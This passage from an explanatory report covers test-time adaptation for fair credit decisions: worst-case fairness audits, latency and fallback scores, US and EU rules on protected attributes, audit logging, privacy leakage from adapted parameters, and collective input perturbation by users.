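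*Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (Shen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to social bias. It considers language models that write stories from prompts unlike those used to make the models safe. After each passage, three classifiers rate its toxicity. If their average rating exceeds a threshold, the system updates only a small add-on to the model, taking ten steps that make a small set of harmless texts more likely. To keep the steps stable, it scales them by sensitivities calculated in advance. It resets the add-on for the next prompt.

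Three other classifiers then scored the stories for bias on a scale from 0 to 1. With adaptation, the average for a four-billion-parameter model on 300 toxic prompts fell from 0.452 to 0.443, a small change given that scores differ by about 0.19 from text to text. Two lower thresholds, which triggered more updates, gave 0.456 and 0.469, both worse than no adaptation. Human raters judged 2 of 20 adapted stories biased, compared with 3 of 20 from the original model. Shen and colleagues state that the method provides no formal safety guarantees. The method also measures offensive or stereotyped wording, so it could miss a lender's model that treats two applicants differently in polite language.

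### Auditing the worst nearby population

None of these adaptations proves anything about fairness in the new population. A different approach leaves the model alone and asks how unfair it could become if the population changed by a limited amount. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, define such an audit. Let $\hat P$ be the lender's labelled sample and $W(Q,\hat P)$ the distance by which people's features would have to move to turn it into another population $Q$. The model passes if

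$$\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P)\le\delta} \big|\text{disparity}(Q)\big| \le \varepsilon$$

The left-hand side is the largest disparity in any population within distance $\delta$. The disparity can be a violation of demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds.

The simplest version lets each person's features move by at most $\delta$, so only people within $\delta$ of the decision boundary can get a different decision. Suppose the model approves 50% of group 0 and 45% of group 1. Another 8% of group 0 are rejected but within $\delta$ of the boundary, and 6% of group 1 are approved but within $\delta$ of it. In the worst case, all of these people cross the boundary, and the gap in approval rates grows from 5 points to $5+8+6=19$.

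A second version limits the average movement instead, so a few people may move far if the others stay where they are. The worst case is then the set of moves that change the gap most per unit of distance. Members of a small group matter most, because each of them has a larger effect on the group's rate. For the first version, Ehyaei and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition. It divides the share of people near the boundary by the share of people in the smaller group and adds the result to the present gap. With 3% of people near the boundary, this adds 6 points if the groups are equally large and 60 points if one group makes up 5% of the population. The true worst case may be lower, but small minorities are still the hardest to protect this way.

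The audit also allows for unrepresentative samples. A theorem states that, with enough data, the worst case around the sample is very likely to be at least as large as the real disparity in the population it came from. To cover a shift as well, Ehyaei and colleagues enlarge the radius by $\alpha/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the sample size. The constant $\alpha$ depends partly on the number of parameters, and they don't calculate it for any particular network. In an experiment on home-equity credit applications, they drew 1,000 people at random, trained and audited a classifier, and repeated this 10,000 times. The audited worst case was usually higher than the disparity in the full dataset, as intended.

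These results require a score that varies smoothly with the features, doesn't use the protected attribute and isn't nearly flat at the decision boundary. Applicants also must not be concentrated at that boundary. A lender that adapts its model to each applicant would have to check these conditions for the adapted predictor as a whole.

The most restrictive assumption limits how the population can change. Ehyaei and colleagues assign an infinite distance to any change in a person's group or outcome, so the audit covers only populations with the same share of repayers in each group as the sample. However large $\delta$ is, the audit excludes the factory closure, which lowers group 1's base rate from 0.5 to 0.3. It also excludes changes in the mix of groups, which the result of Taturyan and colleagues covers.

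The lender also has to choose $\delta$, and without labels it can't confirm that its choice was large enough, because the audit measures distance separately for repayers and defaulters and the lender doesn't yet know which new applicants will repay. The lender can tell from unlabelled applications if a group's features as a whole have moved too far. But even if they have hardly moved, repayers in that group may now have the features that defaulters used to have, and defaulters those of repayers.

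## Computing cost, protected data and contesting a decision

A lender that adapts its model to each applicant must do more computing before each decision, and it may need to know the applicant's race or sex to adapt the model. If the applicant disputes the decision, the lender has to account for a result produced by parameters it has already discarded.

### Adaptation against the clock

Researchers usually test adaptation methods without a time limit, so each batch of data arrives only after the method has finished with the previous one. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) adds time limits. In its main test, nine methods adapted an image classifier to 15 kinds of damage to photographs under 16 limits. Some limits were hard deadlines, while others reduced the value of late answers or capped the total time for adaptation.

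The limits changed which methods were most accurate. A method called CMF was the most accurate on ten of the 15 kinds of damage when there was no limit, but in 240 comparisons with limits it came first in only 29 and did worse than no adaptation in 79. Another method, ETA, never came first without a limit but was the most accurate in 103 of the timed comparisons.

The table shows the strictest deadline, where new photographs arrive as fast as the unadapted network can process them. A method that falls behind has to skip some photographs.

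| Method | Photographs processed | Accuracy on those | Correct answers as a share of all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| AdaBN | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| ETA | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |

AdaBN only recalculates the statistics that the network uses to normalise its internal values, so it almost keeps up with the incoming photographs. ETA and CMF also compute gradients, which makes them more accurate on the photographs they process but too slow to process most of those that arrive.

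The gradient-based methods took 2.4 to 4.9 times as long per batch as the unadapted network. Nearly all of the extra time came after the prediction, because these methods predict first and then update the network for the next batch. Tailoring has to finish its update before predicting, so the applicant waits for the whole update. In the main test, the unadapted network took about 39 milliseconds for 64 photographs. By the formula given earlier, ten tailoring steps would take 21 times as long, or about 0.8 seconds.

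Few loan applicants would mind that delay, but certificates take much longer. Smoothing a tailored model with 100,000 noisy copies and one step per copy requires about as much computing as 300,000 ordinary predictions, which would take three minutes at the same speed. FETA's slowest predictions took about two minutes. Waits this long are acceptable for a mortgage application but not for a card payment.

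### When time runs out before the objective reaches its tolerance

Releasing a prediction from a half-finished adaptation when a system misses its deadline can be worse than not adapting at all. In one test, Sreeram and colleagues gave each method one second to adapt the network, then kept the network fixed. Five of the six gradient-based methods got only 0.1% of the remaining photographs right, compared with 18.2% for the network that never adapted. They argue that adaptation should beat the unadapted model whenever it stops, and that current methods do not achieve this.

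Stopping the adaptation at a time limit can also lead to different decisions for identical applicants. Suppose the lender approves scores of at least 0.6 and uses the repaired objective from the earlier example, which penalises departures from both counterparts' original scores. An applicant with $s=1$ starts at 0.70, and the score falls to 0.62 after one step and to 0.575 after three. If the computer is busy, it may complete only one step before the time limit, and the applicant is approved. An identical applicant is refused if the computer is less busy and has time for three steps.

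The lender should therefore fix the number of steps in advance, low enough to finish on time on its slowest machine, and compute the fallback score first so that an answer is ready. For equality between counterparts, the average of the two original scores is enough. Computing it takes two ordinary predictions, and in the example it gives both people 0.5. The system releases this average if the gap still exceeds the tolerance after the last step. Counterparts who share one adjustment pass or fail this check together.

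People who are similar but not identical may get different scores. If one applicant passes and gets 0.567 while a similar applicant fails and gets 0.5, the fallback has created a difference of 0.067. The lender can avoid this jump by moving gradually from the adapted score to the average as the remaining gap approaches the tolerance.

Refusing everyone whose adjustment doesn't finish would also treat counterparts equally, but it would penalise people whose applications are hard to adjust. These people may belong mostly to one group, so the lender should count how often each group gets the fallback. It should also compare the accuracy of the average and adapted scores, because it has little reason to adapt if the average is nearly as accurate.

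### Protected attributes in United States law

Many fairness methods use a protected attribute when making a decision, which may be illegal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, defined the two main kinds of discrimination in its 2012 manual, *Consumer Laws and Regulations*. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking policy that harms a protected group, unless the policy meets a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well with a less harmful policy.

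The methods differ in how exposed they are to a claim of disparate treatment.

| Method | Does it use the applicant's real attribute? | Can changing only the attribute change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained without the attribute | No | No |
| Vote among counterparts | No, it tries every value | No |
| Tailoring with one adjustment shared by counterparts | Yes, for the final score | Yes, if a gap remains |
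| Separate thresholds for each group | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness layer or shield | Yes | Yes |

Separate thresholds are the clearest case, because the lender holds people to different standards depending on their group, even if it does so to reduce inequality. The vote is easier to defend because its result doesn't depend on the applicant's attribute. However, the underlying model still takes the attribute as an input, and it is unsettled whether a court would accept that.

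In employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both kinds of discrimination. Since 1991 it has also forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This ban would apply directly to an employer that used group thresholds on such a test. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an employer may discard a test because its results differ by race only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

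The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, also recognised disparate-impact claims. The CFPB concluded that the act doesn't authorise such claims and removed them from the regulation in April 2026 with a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which was to take effect 90 days after publication.

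The same rule restricts special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders can offer credit to people who would otherwise struggle to get it. According to the agency's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. This removes one of the few legal ways for a lender to use these attributes openly.

The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued the CFPB over the rule on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second suit against the rule.

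Disparate-impact liability also remains under other laws. A 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate this liability "to the maximum degree possible", but an executive order can't repeal a statute. The CFPB acknowledges that the Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that mortgage lenders therefore still face such claims. The CFPB's rule doesn't alter state laws, and it matters most for products such as credit cards, car loans and personal loans.

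A mortgage lender could face one claim for a gap in approval rates and another for using group thresholds to close it. In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down a New Jersey rule on disparate impact, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law bars (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

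Until the courts settle the matter, a US lender probably takes less risk if it uses protected attributes only to test and choose models, not to make individual decisions. This would rule out shields, fairness layers and any tailoring that uses the attribute. Some lenders lack the data anyway because Regulation B limits the collection of protected information, although lenders must record race for certain home loans (BankersOnline, *Part 1002*).

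### European rules on sensitive data

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age aren't on this list. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception that let providers, the organisations that develop AI systems or have them developed, use special-category data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examined this exception in light of a conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

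The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced the exception with a broader one, Article 4a, in July 2026. The new exception also covers deployers, such as a lender that uses a system it has bought, and systems that aren't high-risk. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. The organisation may not give anyone else access to the sensitive data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. According to the National Law Review, EU data protection authorities had asked in January for the exception to stay narrow.

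A vote among counterparts doesn't need this exception, because the system tries every ethnicity without using data on the applicant's own. A shield that equalises approval rates across ethnic groups does need it, because it requires data on each applicant's group. Article 4a refers to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, which may help the lender's case. But the shield would process sensitive data about every applicant for as long as it ran. It is unclear whether that counts as strictly necessary, or when the bias would count as corrected, at which point the lender must delete the data.

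Article 4a permits only the use of the data. Equality law determines whether a lender may then give two people different decisions because of their ethnicity.

Organisations can already rely on Article 4a of the AI Act, but most of the Act's duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment, will apply only from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

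### A model that changes and then changes back

The AI Act also has rules for systems that change after deployment. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

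Adapting a model to an applicant and then resetting it probably isn't a modification in this sense. The rule that maps an application to a decision stays the same for the next applicant, and the adapted parameters are an intermediate result in computing a score. This interpretation holds only if the initial assessment covered the adapted predictor, including the objective, the step size and the number of steps. A provider that later changes any of these changes the rule for every applicant and may need a new assessment.

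A model that keeps its updates changes from one applicant to the next, so the provider would have to set and document limits on how much it may change. A shield is harder to classify because its policy stays fixed but its decisions depend on counts that change with every applicant. The definitions don't explicitly cover temporary changes or running counts, so regulators could take a different view of either.

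If a lender buys a high-risk model and adds tailoring that counts as a substantial modification, the lender may legally become the model's provider and take on all of a provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider would have to supply technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing.

### Reproducing a disputed decision

Suppose the applicant from the earlier logistic example, who has $s=1$ and $n=0$, contests a refusal. The lender started with $w=0.8$ and $b=-0.4$, took one step of size 5 on the squared gap between counterparts, and approves applicants whose probability is at least 0.5. An auditor tries to reproduce the result.

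| What the auditor runs | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The model without adaptation | 0.599 | Approve |
| The adaptation, with a step size of 2 | 0.552 | Approve |
| The adaptation, with the attribute coded as ±½ | 0.541 | Approve |
| The adaptation exactly as the lender ran it | 0.481 | Refuse |

Only the last run reproduces the refusal. Testing only the unadapted model could also mislead an auditor about fairness. That model would approve this applicant and refuse the counterpart, whereas the deployed system refuses both, so the auditor would report a violation that the adaptation has removed. An auditor could also miss a problem, because the unadapted model may pass a test while the adjustments create differences in how people are treated.

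To contest the refusal, the applicant can use the audit to show that they would have got the loan without the correction, and that the correction lowered only their group's scores because of how the lender coded the attribute. The lender could reply that it also refuses people in the other group who have the same finances. It is unclear which argument would succeed in a US court.

To make such an audit possible, the lender has to log everything that affects the adjustment. Alet and colleagues' prediction routine for CNGrad takes six inputs: the model, its trained weights, the objective, the step size, the number of steps and the application. These are enough to repeat the calculation if nothing in it is random, because the scales and shifts always start from the same values.

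- The application exactly as the model received it, including how the lender coded each feature.
- The version of the starting parameters.
- The objective, with any neighbours or reference group it used.
- The step size, the number of steps and any rule for stopping early.
- The random seed, if the objective or a certificate uses noise.
- The software and hardware, because different machines round numbers differently and a score near the threshold could cross it.
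- The remaining gap, the tolerance and whether the system used the fallback.

The seed determines which random numbers the system draws. The auditor should repeat the decision with the logged seed and then with others. If 40 of 100 seeds lead to approval, the refusal depended largely on the seed. The lender must also commit to a seed before it sees any result, because otherwise it could try several and keep the one that gives the answer it wants.

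To test for fairness, the auditor then repeats the whole procedure for the counterpart and for some similar applicants, and compares the final scores.

Methods need a longer log when their decision about one person depends on data about others. To reproduce a decision by the fairness layer, an auditor needs the scores and groups of everyone in the batch. For a shield, the auditor needs only the four running counts, the shield's policy, and the applicant's own group, recommendation and cost. In Europe, keeping such a log may conflict with the duty to delete sensitive data. One way to avoid this is to keep only the counts and ask applicants who contest a decision to state their group again.

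US lenders must already keep records of applications and either tell refused applicants the specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. A lender that derived those reasons from its unadapted model would be explaining the wrong decision; in the example, that model would have granted the loan.

### What adaptation reveals about people

Alet and colleagues raise a privacy concern about tailoring but don't test it. They suggest that the starting model may contain less information about each person in the training data, because it doesn't have to fit every case as closely on its own. But a tailored prediction extracts more information from the query, so it could leak more about the applicant.

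The logistic model shows how this could happen. One step on the squared gap between counterparts changes $b$ by some amount $\Delta b$. It changes $v$, the weight on the applicant's finances $n$, by exactly $n$ times as much:

$$\frac{\Delta v}{\Delta b} = n$$

Suppose $v=1$ before the step and the applicant has $n=0.5$. A step of size 5 then raises $b$ by 0.082 and $v$ by 0.041. Anyone who sees both changes can divide the change in $v$ by the change in $b$ to recover $n$, the applicant's finances. The calculation fails only if $b$ doesn't change. CNGrad adjusts scales and shifts inside a network, so the relation is less direct, but the changes still depend on the application.

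The lender should therefore protect adapted parameters as carefully as the application itself. It doesn't need to store them, since an auditor can recompute them from the log. A model that keeps its updates instead of resetting may also retain some information about earlier applicants.

Alet and colleagues also point out that better defences against altered inputs can harm privacy. People sometimes wear or display patterns that confuse facial recognition, and a more robust system would recognise them anyway.

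### Correction by the users

Altered inputs can also help people whom a system serves badly. Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026), in *Test-Time Collective Action*, propose that users correct a model's errors without the provider's cooperation. In their example, a photo-sharing platform's automatic labels are wrong more often for some users' photographs, so fewer people find those photographs.

The users first pool their access to the platform. They submit public images, record the probabilities that the platform returns, and train five networks to imitate it. They then search for one small pixel change for each kind of image that makes these networks more likely to give the right label. Every affected user adds the change to their photographs before uploading them. The platform's parameters stay the same, so this method adapts the input instead of the model.

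Bhange and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FairFace. Modest-sized groups of users closed most of the accuracy gap for the worst-served categories and also reduced differences in true-positive rates. Users acting alone needed up to 308 times as many queries in total for similar accuracy. Pooling could require fewer total queries than acting alone with as few as five to ten members.

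The method isn't guaranteed to work, because a change that works on the imitations may fail on the platform. Failure could be more likely if the provider adapted its model to each query, since the model would process each altered image with new parameters. Smoothing could also make the users' changes less effective, because it makes a classifier less sensitive to small alterations to its input. A provider that smoothed its model to certify individual fairness might therefore deprive users of this remedy.

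The method would work badly for loans. Each user has to choose the change for the correct label, which is easy when the user can see that an image shows a dog. Loan applicants can't be sure they will repay, and all of them would choose the change for "will repay", including those who won't. The method would also have to change facts on the application form, such as income, which would make them false, whereas slightly altering a pixel misleads nobody.
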